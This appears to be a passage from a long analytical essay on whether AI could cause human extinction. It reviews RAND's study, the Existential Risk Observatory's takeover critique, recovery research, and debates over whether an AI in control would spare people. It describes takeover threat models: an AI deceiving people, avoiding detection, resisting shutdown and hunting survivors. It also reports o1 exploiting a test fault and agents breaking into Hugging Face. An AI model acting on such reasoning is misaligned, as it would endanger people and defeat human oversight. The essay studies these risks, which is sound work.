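### Climate manipulation

Vermeer doesn't think ordinary climate change would kill everyone, even if AI accelerated it. People would move to places that were still habitable, including the poles if necessary. Ord and another philosopher, William MacAskill, also consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low, though other researchers call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored", as ÓhÉigeartaigh reports.

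Deliberate heating could use industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. RAND's report calls this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

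The team added that it was unclear how AI would help to do this. An operation nearly as large as the world's plastic industry would be very hard to hide, and whoever ran it would have to evade international monitoring until it was too late to respond. In this case, humanity's survival depends mainly on other people noticing and intervening, because living far apart would not protect people if the whole planet became uninhabitable.

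In its study, RAND rejected nuclear war as a means of extinction, left open whether disease could kill everyone, and found that deliberately heating the planet physically could. It concluded that extinction by these means isn't plausible unless a person or an AI intends it, and that even then the obstacles would be considerable. People sometimes cite the study as proof that AI can't kill everyone, which overstates its findings. The report gives no probability of extinction, and Vermeer says the team doubted that such numbers were useful for making policy.

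### The four capabilities

RAND's report says an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- a way to control key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to survive and keep working without people to maintain it

According to Vermeer, an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. But he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

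According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's AI cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios writes that AI would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could get into other people's systems but were poor at hiding their actions.

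The four capabilities may not all be necessary, because a human group could supply the objective and use AI as a tool. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that carried out nerve agent attacks and hoped to wipe out everyone except its own members. The cult had several thousand members, so even complete success might not have ended the species, but its example shows that a few people do want something close to extinction.

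An AI might also kill everyone as a by-product of other aims, for instance through the large-scale changes to the environment that ÓhÉigeartaigh describes. RAND rejects accidental extinction by geoengineering on the grounds that anyone working at that scale would have to hide it from other people. This is a good answer as long as other people can intervene. An AI that already held power would have nobody to hide from, so it might need neither the objective nor the deception. (Whether it would have reason to keep people alive is a separate question.)

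### Why the last fraction is the hardest

The table shows how many of today's 8.2 billion people would survive disasters of increasing severity.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99994% | just under 5,000 |

A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about as many people as now live in Germany. Vermeer gives the example of a pathogen that kills 99.99% of the people it infects. Even if it infected everyone, more than 800,000 people would survive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. Some forecasting studies define extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, which is fewer than one person in 1.6 million.

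How many people a weapon reaches can matter more than how deadly it is. Suppose a disease infects 99% of humanity and kills 99.99% of those it infects. About 83 million people would survive, nearly all of them because they never caught it. Raising the disease's lethality to 100% would kill only about 800,000 more.

Those people survived because they live far from others, had warning, had supplies or were resistant, and some of these advantages would help them again. They are also spread out. An attack on a large city can kill a million people, while an equally difficult attack on a remote valley might kill fifty. The effort per death therefore rises steeply as fewer people remain.

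However, people who survive the disaster itself may die soon afterwards. If a disease killed 99.99% of people everywhere, a city of a million would have 100 survivors, with no electricity and perhaps nobody who knew how to farm. Many might starve or die of ordinary injuries. The 820,000 in the table are the people alive when the killing stops, and far fewer could be alive a year later. An untouched island with 5,000 inhabitants might have better prospects than thousands of tiny groups in ruined cities.

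### An AI that gains control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on risks of human extinction, replied to RAND's report a month after it came out. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that RAND asked how easily each weapon could kill everyone directly, whereas an AI could take control first and kill people later.

Conquerors rarely have to kill everyone. The Observatory gives the example of the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. The same share of the world's population today would be about a million people. The Observatory says that once an AI was in control, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A comment under the post adds that the AI would be in no hurry, and could order some people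 to kill others or to build weapons under a false pretext.

Killing the last survivors would be much easier over a long period. If an AI in control made the population shrink by 10% a year, fewer than 5,000 people would be left after about 136 years, and no single year would require a disaster nearly as lethal as those in RAND's scenarios. Hiding would also become less useful, because a shelter with ten years of food could save people from a nuclear winter but not from an enemy still searching for them in the eleventh year.

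The Observatory's criticism is a little unfair to RAND, whose report does discuss follow-up attacks on survivors. But the report describes an AI carrying them out secretly or while society collapses, which would be much harder than doing so as an established ruler.

Rotterdam is a weaker precedent than the death toll suggests. The bombing followed several days of fighting against an army that could occupy the country. Most Dutch people could also expect to live if they surrendered, and people who expected to die would have had more reason to keep fighting. The occupation ended after five years because other countries had not surrendered. An AI would have to subdue or win over every government that could resist it, and keep control permanently.

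The Observatory suggests that an AI might do this partly without force, by manipulating what people believe through the media, or by stealing money and hiring people to do whatever it couldn't do itself. The Observatory concedes in its post that all this is speculative and that calculations can't do much to prove or disprove it.

One objection is that the Observatory assumes an AI takeover when it needs to show that one would happen. One commenter accused it of changing the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is only 1% likely can accept the Observatory's argument and still put the chance of extinction through a takeover at no more than 1%.

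But the objection narrows what RAND has shown. The dispersal argument is strong against a terrorist pandemic or a nuclear war, because these disasters eventually end. It is much weaker against an opponent that stays in power, so the number of remote islands offers little reassurance to someone who thinks takeover is fairly likely.

### Combined and successive disasters

RAND's report acknowledges that a capable adversary might also combine several methods, in which case a less lethal pathogen could still contribute to extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly thinks that disease could most plausibly cause extinction in combination with other factors. A nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, but it would leave the survivors much less able to deal with other threats.

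If three disasters each killed 99% of the people alive at the time, they would leave 82 million, then 820,000, then 8,200. That calculation assumes that surviving one disaster makes a person no more likely to survive the next. A remote island with its own food supply might protect people from all three, so the second and third would kill far fewer than 99% of the remaining survivors. The combination is most dangerous if what protects people from one disaster doesn't protect them from the others. An underground shelter, for example, protects people from radiation, but not from starvation if crops won't grow when they come out.

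The disasters also don't need to share a cause. RAND warns that a viable group of survivors could still face a high risk of extinction because they would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* gives the example of survivors who had permanently lost industrial technology and couldn't deflect an asteroid, but thought even this fairly unlikely.

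Natural disasters alone would probably take a very long time to kill off a reasonably large population. At a rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of extinction over 1,000 years is about 0.1%. Early humans also lacked industrial technology, so comparing survivors with them has some merit. But that rate would be too low for a few thousand people on a damaged planet, because one bad harvest or epidemic could kill them all.

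### Dependence on human labour

To hunt down survivors, an AI would have to keep running, and AI currently depends on people to operate power stations, repair cables and replace broken computers. RAND considered a scenario in which an AI used drones to spread a disease, and concluded that once enough people had died, the infrastructure the AI relied on would almost certainly shut down, stopping it while a fraction of humanity was still alive.

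Better robots could remove this protection. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) point out in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that millions of robots are already in use, but their count includes self-driving cars, household machines and drones, and a delivery drone can't rebuild a transformer. They describe the market for humanoid robots as still nascent and say that many problems remain in making general-purpose AI models practical for robots. Even so, they think a generally capable robot could plausibly arrive in the near future, and that a single software update might then be enough to make millions of existing machines serve an attacker.

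Their worked example of a catastrophic robot attack is an assault on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which would put about a million people in direct danger, or only about one person in 8,000 worldwide. An AI also wouldn't need robots for everything. In one scenario from a RAND exercise on AGI, an AI controls water and power systems as well as robots and drones. Shutting off a city's electricity requires far less physical skill than keeping it on for years after all the engineers have died.

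The relevant milestone is a fully self-sufficient AI population, which Cotra (2026) describes in *Self-sufficient AI* as one that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. In January 2026 she thought this could plausibly happen between 2031 and 2036. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they debate the shortcomings of today's humanoid robots and the importance of tacit knowledge, meaning skills that workers have but have never written down. For example, an experienced technician may know from the sound of a pump that it is about to fail, which a robot could not learn from a manual.

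This disagreement affects how to read forecasts of extinction within a decade, such as Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% by about 2036. If Lee is right, an AI that killed everyone by then would probably also destroy itself, unless it could get by on little equipment for long enough to finish. If Cotra is right, AI might become self-sufficient just in time. An AI that only had to outlast some isolated villages would need much less industry than one trying to grow.

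AI's dependence on people is therefore a good reason to doubt that it could kill everyone in 2026, but this dependence may only delay the danger. An AI that planned ahead could wait until it no longer needed human workers. It might not have to do much in the meantime, because companies already want robots for jobs they can't fill. As companies automate power stations and factories for ordinary commercial reasons, they also remove one of the barriers on RAND's list.

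### Means that nobody has considered

RAND's method can only cover weapons that people know about. The Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and the climate, and that the team was in effect trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than itself. A military planner in 1900 who carefully listed every known way to destroy a city would have left out the atomic bomb.

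New dangers keep appearing. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all existing life. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the biologists' concern that these bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Few lists of threats to humanity would have included mirror bacteria ten years earlier.

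A commenter on the Observatory's post replied that even a very intelligent AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics of RAND should name a strategy that would work. This demand is reasonable, because if "it will think of something" is an acceptable argument, no evidence about any particular weapon could count against extinction. An unknown weapon would also need energy, materials and time, and would have to reach people in the same remote places as a known one.

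Demanding a concrete extinction plan also has limits, since nobody should publish a workable one and a superintelligence might find methods that its critics can't. RAND's results are a good guide to what present technology could do, but a poorer guide to what might be possible after decades of AI-driven research. RAND examined only three kinds of threat, and found that one of them, climate manipulation, could physically kill everyone without the use of a weapon.

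## Whether survivors of an AI catastrophe could rebuild

If a catastrophe leaves survivors, they will have to feed themselves and raise children, and their descendants may or may not rebuild an industrial society. Someone can be confident that some people would survive and still doubt that they would rebuild, and a permanent failure to recover would also be an existential catastrophe.

Few people have studied whether survivors of a global catastrophe could rebuild. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that no university has a department for the subject and suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time on it than anyone else. In a 2020 analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez imagines three disasters after which the world's food, water, power and government systems all collapse,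 and judges how likely each is to cause extinction within about a generation.

| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and a worse nuclear winter | Fairly unlikely |

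### How few people would be enough

The minimum viable population is the smallest number of people with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000, assuming a reasonable balance of the sexes. Even a smaller group might survive, because low diversity only makes inherited illness more common. She cites research tracing today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews to about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. The population grew rapidly, though it has higher rates of several inherited diseases.

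This is only a genetic minimum. A village of 500 could have enough diversity and still starve after two bad harvests. Rodriguez therefore expects extinction to become more likely than not well before the population falls that low, when somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people are left worldwide. That range is her best guess and doesn't come from a population model.

She is more optimistic about larger numbers of survivors because they would live in many separate groups, and humanity would go extinct only if every group died out. If each of n groups independently has a probability q of dying out, the chance that they all do is qⁿ. For example, if 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000.

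The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If the same people live in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 45%. If each group's chance of dying out is instead 90%, the highest figure Rodriguez thinks reasonable, the chance of extinction falls to about 1 in 5,000. Nobody has the data to settle whether 90% or 99% is closer to the truth. Rodriguez also warns that the formula underestimates the chance of extinction if the groups' fates are connected.

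Groups of ten would probably have to join others to last. Rodriguez estimates that such a group would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another, based on a rough calculation that ignores mountains and seas. Survivors could find one another faster by lighting fires on high ground, repairing radios, or heading for cities and railway lines.

### Food

Survivors would at first live on supplies left in shops and warehouses. After the mildest of the three disasters she considers, Rodriguez expects these supplies to keep some people alive for one to ten years. If only 800,000 people were left, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last at least 50 years, so most food would spoil before anyone could eat it.

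After that, people would have to farm, fish or hunt. Rodriguez estimates that 1 to 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers. In the mildest disaster, she thinks more than 50 million people could still feed themselves, even if most of these farmers died or lost their land and seeds.

Everyone else would have to learn, and they might fail. When the Franklin expedition was stranded in the Arctic, its more than 100 fit and well-supplied explorers slowly died because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did.

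A nuclear winter would make farming much harder, though Rodriguez says the known causes of extreme cooling would last only 1 to 10 years. Some countries also produce far more food than they need. According to the *End Notes* to MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*, Australia produces about six times as many calories per person as its people consume, and New Zealand about four times. These figures include crops grown for export, fuel and animal feed, and harvests would shrink without imported fuel and fertiliser.

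The data on food stocks and farm output are fairly solid, but forecasting survival from them takes a lot of judgement. Rodriguez acknowledges this and records how long she spent on each question. She spent 5–10 hours on whether people could live without modern food, water and power systems after the mildest disaster, and 1–2 hours on violence after the second disaster. She spent only about an hour on whether 800,000 scattered people would survive droughts, storms and disease, although her conclusion about the worst disaster depends heavily on the answer.

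### Rebuilding industry

Some places have recovered from terrible losses. MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* reports that Hiroshima had about 357,000 people by 1955, more than before the atomic bomb. The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans, but the book, drawing partly on Ord's *The Precipice*, notes that European wages more than doubled over the following century. However, Hiroshima had the rest of Japan to help it rebuild, and after a worldwide collapse there might be no undamaged region to send help.

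A small population doesn't rule out civilisation. The world had about 80 million people in 2500 BC, roughly as many as would remain if 99% of humanity died today. What We Owe The Future concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because growing from a small population is different from suddenly being reduced to one.

In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Jehn (2024) estimates that going from hunting and gathering back to modern industry would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. This includes roughly 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to develop complex states and 500 to industrialise.

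The best evidence is for the middle stage, the growth from simple to complex societies. Wand and Hoyer's peer-reviewed study of 23 historical regions, which Jehn summarises, found that this typically took about 2,500 years. For the development of farming, Jehn relies partly on Riris and colleagues, who combined radiocarbon data from 16 earlier studies and found that most population declines took 100–500 years to reverse. He found no specific study of industrialisation, so he estimated how long it took from the falling share of workers in farming.

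His total also assumes favourable conditions throughout. Jehn thinks people would probably get back to a pre-industrial society but is unsure whether they would get further. Industrialisation arguably began only once, in Britain, and historians still disagree about why.

Rodriguez gives a wider range in a draft on recovery. Her best guess is 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000. She finished the draft in April 2020 and published it more than two years later, with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She assumes that surviving knowledge and equipment would make industrialisation 3 to 90 times as fast as the first time. Much of this speedup comes from surviving institutions and values, which she thinks could speed recovery up by 5 to 10 times, though she calls this view very speculative. There are firmer grounds for expecting books to help, since about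 80,000 libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. However, she expects books to speed recovery up by a factor of only 1.1 to 2.

The longer recovery takes, the more likely it is that another disaster will kill everyone first. If recovery takes T years on average, and natural hazards have a 1-in-N chance of causing extinction each year, the chance of recovering in time is about N ÷ (N + T). With a recovery time of 30,000 years and the 1-in-870,000 rate based on the survival of the genus *Homo*, the chance is 97%. Rodriguez also tries a rate of 1 in 14,000, which lowers it to 32%. That rate is hard to believe as a long-run average, because it would have given our species less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, but it is more plausible for a small population on a damaged planet.

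A shortage of fuel might also prevent recovery. *Irrecoverable collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels, so a new industrial society couldn't start as the first one did. But according to *What We Owe The Future*, surface coal reserves held about 7,800 exajoules of energy in 2010, slightly more than humanity got from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. Continued mining will gradually deplete these reserves.

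By the time Rodriguez published her draft, she thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for thousands of years. What We Owe The Future is more hopeful, arguing that even 15 degrees of warming would leave North America, Europe and China below the temperatures that kill the major food crops, although parts of the tropics would exceed them for some of the year.

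Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for the book *How Worlds Collapse*, also says in a comment on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* that he considers both extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse unlikely. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* criticises people who worry about existential risk for treating recovery as trivial without much argument. This criticism is fair about industrialisation, where the only evidence is a single case, but less fair about farming, which several regions developed independently.

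### AI disasters that end

All these estimates assume the disaster is over and survivors only have to deal with its effects. This would be true of many AI disasters.

For example, a terrorist group might use AI to design a virus that kills most of humanity and then dies out because it can no longer spread. AI's role in the design would make little difference to the survivors, and Rodriguez's worst case would be a reasonable guide to their prospects. The same is true of a nuclear war that starts because someone used AI to deceive a government. The attackers might strike again, but Rodriguez doubts that people who can barely feed themselves could use weapons of mass destruction. She is less confident if all the survivors live in one small region, where a single attack could reach everyone.

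An AI system might also fail without anyone intending harm. If it ran many countries' electricity grids, it could cause blackouts and famine before engineers could switch it off. Studies of collapse are useful here too, but may underestimate how many places would fail at once. Rodriguez describes an experiment in which participants ran imaginary power companies serving ten cities. Participants who let cities share spare electricity were 35 times more likely to suffer a failure in all ten. Running every grid with the same AI model could connect them in a similar way.

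If AI had run the power grid for decades, few engineers might know how to operate the grid once the AI was switched off. Engineers could consult manuals, but much practical skill is hard to learn from books.

People may also not know at first whether they can switch a system off. *What We Owe The Future* sets out the argument that a wide range of goals would give a capable AI reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. Engineers might think a system was broken and then discover that it was working against them.

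### An adversary that persists

If a hostile AI survives the catastrophe and keeps acting against people, the central assumption in the case for recovery, that the danger has passed, is false. Survivors might have enough food, genetic diversity and technical knowledge to rebuild and still fail because the AI attacks them whenever they try.

The qⁿ formula gives a low chance of extinction by assuming that the groups fail independently, but a hostile AI could threaten them all. If r is the chance that it finds and kills every group, the chance of extinction becomes r + (1 − r)qⁿ. In the example with 800 groups, qⁿ is about 1 in 3,000. If r is 10%, the chance of extinction is just over 10%, and making qⁿ smaller hardly helps. More groups could still help by lowering r, since the AI would have more people to find.

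The things that help survivors recover from an ordinary disaster could expose them to a hostile AI. Fires, radio signals, large fields, gatherings in cities and, later, electric lights would show it where people were. Staying hidden would mean living in small groups, perhaps too small to avoid inbreeding or survive a bad year. Rodriguez expects fear of other groups to fade within years or decades, as diseases die out and competition for food eases, but people hiding from an AI would still have a reason to stay apart.

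The island of Hispaniola after Columbus arrived is a closer comparison for this case than the bombing of Hiroshima, which ended and left Japan able to rebuild. Hispaniola's Taino population, which estimates put at anywhere from 60,000 to 8 million, was virtually extinct within 50 years, according to a study quoted in What We Owe The Future. The Taino could not recover from the first shock in peace, because the newcomers stayed. The comparison isn't exact, since people of Taino descent are alive today and disease caused much of the death toll.

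A hostile AI might not last if it still depended on people to keep its equipment running. According to Rodriguez, some places would lose electricity within 4 to 24 hours of a collapse, while a very robust power station such as the Hoover Dam could in theory run for several years without staff. People who outlasted the AI could then begin to rebuild, as after any other disaster.

### Whether people would build dangerous AI again

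If people recovered, they might end up rebuilding the technology that had caused the disaster. Surviving AI models could make this happen sooner. A model on a working computer might teach people to repair a generator or make antibiotics, including practical details that books leave out. But running a model that had helped cause the catastrophe could be extremely dangerous.

The speed of recovery also matters. People who rebuilt within a few decades might inherit working computers and stored AI models, but some of them would remember what had gone wrong. If recovery took a thousand years, the old computers would almost certainly be useless, and people would have to learn to make advanced chips again. They would have more time to prepare but would know about the catastrophe only from records or legends.

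Survivors might decide never to build powerful AI again. Rodriguez doubts that a disaster caused by technology would turn people against technology for long, because every group would have to reject it indefinitely. She can't think of a technology that has been banned everywhere and has no working substitute. Giving up only advanced AI would be easier, since a society can have tractors, vaccines and electricity without it. But a country that built it anyway could gain an advantage over the rest.

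A first collapse would also be evidence that civilisation is fragile. What We Owe The Future illustrates this with someone who is 90% confident that a society at today's level of technology has a 1% chance of collapsing within a century, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 40%. Overall, this person puts the chance of collapse at about 5%. If a collapse happens, the probability that the 40% figure is correct rises from 10% to 82%. The person should then put the chance of a second collapse, once civilisation has recovered, at about 33%.

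MacAskill chose these numbers only as an illustration and says a more realistic calculation would give a smaller increase. The calculation also assumes that the rebuilt society would be as likely to collapse as the first. People who knew how the first collapse happened might be more careful, but they would have to persuade later generations, who had never seen a catastrophe, to keep taking the same precautions.

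## Whether an AI in control would kill people or keep them alive

Suppose misaligned AIs have taken over and people can no longer resist them. Early warnings have already failed, and living somewhere remote or being good at rebuilding offers little protection from an opponent that stays in power. The number of deaths then depends mainly on the AIs' goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a misaligned superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call this outcome "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival. They add that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend.

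In a Redwood Research essay on deaths from AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt estimates about a 25% chance that everyone dies after a takeover. Averaging over the ways a takeover might go, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die.

### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

The argument that AI would kill everyone doesn't assume that it would hate people. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

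In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares first argues that an AI could probably get more of whatever it wants with more energy, and that living things contain a lot of it. He recalls, from an old calculation he hasn't rechecked, that burning the life on a square metre of land yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. The Sun has vastly more energy, but an indifferent AI could expand into space to use it and would still harvest the living world as long as that yielded more energy than it took to collect. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze.

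Christiano disagrees with Soares about how likely people are to die, but he thinks an AI-run industry that grew as fast as possible would ruin the climate. He considers this danger more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere. Greenblatt adds that the industry might boil the oceans, or that the AIs might take the Earth apart for materials.

Soares also expects an AI to get rid of potential rivals. People who had just built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first. The AI could monitor everyone and stop any attempt, but Soares thinks killing people would be much easier.

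The argument that an AI would kill people because they threaten it is most convincing just after a takeover, when the AI's hold on power is new. The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Soares that even several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with feeding that person. Christiano estimates that a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources for security and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. A secure AI would therefore gain very little by killing people, but that would be enough reason for an AI that didn't care about them.

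An AI that is indifferent to people might also be harmless if it wanted very little. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, doubts that companies would stop at such a system. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another one. Companies want AI that can solve very hard problems, and he argues that training for this makes an AI persistent.

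His example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024. In one security test, o1 was supposed to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model found a second fault that gave it access to the system running the test, started a new copy of the program and made it output the secret answer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face two years later went much further to learn how a test would grade them.

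These systems were persistent at narrow tasks, which doesn't show that a future system would want all the energy of the Sun. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only one ambitious AI. If a hundred AIs shared power and just one wanted to expand without limit, it would keep growing after the others had stopped. Greenblatt also expects fast growth in that case, unless the other AIs fought it or all the AIs agreed on limits.

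### Whether people could earn their survival

People sometimes argue that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. The usual explanation for why we don't trade with ants is that they have nothing we want, and that we could take it if they did. Grace (2023), in *We don’t trade with ants*, rejects this explanation and notes that ants can't understand an offer or make a promise, while people can do both.

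Economics seems to offer a more general reason to hope that an AI would keep people alive. By the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. With trade, Freedonia can make 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania can make 45 hot dogs, and they can exchange 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia then works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

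However, the calculation is based on Sylvania continuing to exist, and Freedonia might do even better by seizing its land. After the car arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay, and their numbers fell sharply. Similarly, an AI might get far more value from the sunlight and land people need than people could ever pay for them. Soares expects an AI to stop trading with people as soon as it could turn the matter in their bodies into a better trading partner.

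People could try to make a deal with the AI while they still had something to offer, such as help running its computers. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, another supplement to the book, replies that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep the deal, because nobody could punish it for cheating. An AI that still depended on human workers would have a strong reason to keep many of them alive, but only until robots could replace them.

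### How little it would cost to spare people

An AI that expected to stay in power for billions of years could eventually use the resources of many galaxies. For the AI, the main drawback of sparing people would be a delay at the start, during which some distant galaxies would move out of reach. This loss would be very small. If the resources within reach shrank steadily to nothing over 10 billion years, for example, the AI would lose one ten-billionth of the total by starting a year later.

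Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He thinks keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI down by more like a month than a year. Greenblatt similarly expects a delay of probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year, and a loss of well under a billionth of long-run resources.

In the comments on his essay, Greenblatt describes how an AI might keep people alive while it expands. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters for everyone, slow down briefly while it moved people into them, and then carry on. Leaving the Earth undamaged would delay the AI more, because it would have to do more of its early building in space, but he thinks the delay would still be less than three years and probably less than one.

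The option Greenblatt considers that would use the fewest resources, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI has, is to scan people's brains and run them as software, or "upload" them. He counts uploading as death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection. Some of the survivors in his estimate might therefore have no bodies, although he says counting every upload without informed consent as a death wouldn't change his numbers much.

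If keeping people alive takes so few resources, an AI with only a slight wish to do so might do it. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Societies spend far more than that on minor concerns, such as respecting gods most of their members don't believe in.

Even if sparing humanity took few resources, an AI would still need a motive to do it. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that built a Dyson sphere could leave a gap for the Earth and lose very little energy. Yudkowsky observes that the same fraction of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. This is a good reply to people who think that the size of the solar system makes humanity safe. It doesn't refute Christiano or Greenblatt, who both think an AI might have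 a slight motive to spare people, out of concern for them or because someone else would reward it for doing so.

### Whether an AI would care slightly

Christiano argues that humans, the only clear example of a highly intelligent species, care a little about weaker creatures. Humans kill cows for food, but most would not kill them for no benefit. He estimates that humanity would give more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of weak creatures. An AI that cared a thousand times less would still spend a billionth.

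Modern AI systems also learn by imitating people, and developers reward them for appearing kind. Christiano thinks that minds tend to form messy collections of preferences, and that there are many ways for an AI to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it. He can see arguments for lowering the chance of this to 50%, but not to 10%.

One commenter on Redwood Research's essay objects that this generalises from a single example, and that minds that developed under different conditions may have quite different desires. Christiano himself is worried because evolution shaped people's kindness before they were very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as those systems become more intelligent. If kindness were a serious disadvantage during that training, it might eventually disappear.

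Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely. A commenter on Redwood Research's site argues that if training had made an AI really care about people, it would probably also have prevented a takeover, so a takeover is evidence that the AI doesn't care. This is a good reason to be more pessimistic, but its strength depends on how much the AI would have to care. Preventing a takeover might require an AI that cares a great deal about what people want, while sparing people afterwards might require only a billionth as much concern.

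#### A slight preference and a small share

A more technical objection is that an AI that cares slightly about people need not give them even a slight share of its resources. A commenter compares this to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about humans might always have something it would rather do with a galaxy, even if that galaxy were only a billionth of the universe.

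Suppose an AI spends a share *s* of its resources on people and the rest on its main goal, and cares a billion times more about the main goal. If its satisfaction is proportional to spending, so that it maximises *s* + 1,000,000,000(1 − *s*), the best choice is *s* = 0, and it doesn't keep people alive. If each additional unit of spending matters less than the last, so that it maximises log(*s*) + 1,000,000,000 log(1 − *s*), the best choice with the same weights is to give people about a billionth of its resources, which keeps them alive.

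Greenblatt replies that he isn't assuming diminishing returns of this kind. He uses "slight concern" to mean a willingness to make small sacrifices in the decisions the AI actually faces, however rich it becomes. For instance, an AI might be weakly averse to killing people who already exist. He points out that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

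His examples show that a mind can care in this way, but not that an AI probably would. One critic suspects that a superintelligence would lose this insensitivity to scale because keeping it would make the AI less capable. Greenblatt thinks it is far from obvious that every advanced mind would care only about how matter across the universe is finally arranged. They disagree about how training shapes AI motives, which nobody can yet predict well.

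#### Concern for a distorted idea of humans

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, the book's main supplement on this question, argues that an AI's concern for people would probably be for something slightly different. Humans care about nature, but many would, if they could, remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that liked humans might likewise want to change them.

Even an AI that wanted to give "free people what they want" could go wrong in many ways. It might grant every wish, and humanity would end when the first person wished for its destruction. It might hold people to the moral views of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, because these worms are the most numerous. Yudkowsky and Soares use these outcomes to illustrate how few kinds of concern would lead to a good future, and don't predict any of them.

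Many of the outcomes they describe would be terrible but would leave people alive, such as a world stuck with the values of the 2020s. The argument is therefore stronger against hopes for a good future than against hopes for survival. It does bear on survival if an AI would be satisfied with a substitute for people, which one commenter compares to a child who wants a pet and is happy with a plush toy. An AI might replace people with simpler beings that praised it all day, and Soares would count that as killing us. Greenblatt's definition of death includes changes that turn people into completely different people without their consent, so part of this disagreement is about which outcomes are likely, not just about how to define death.

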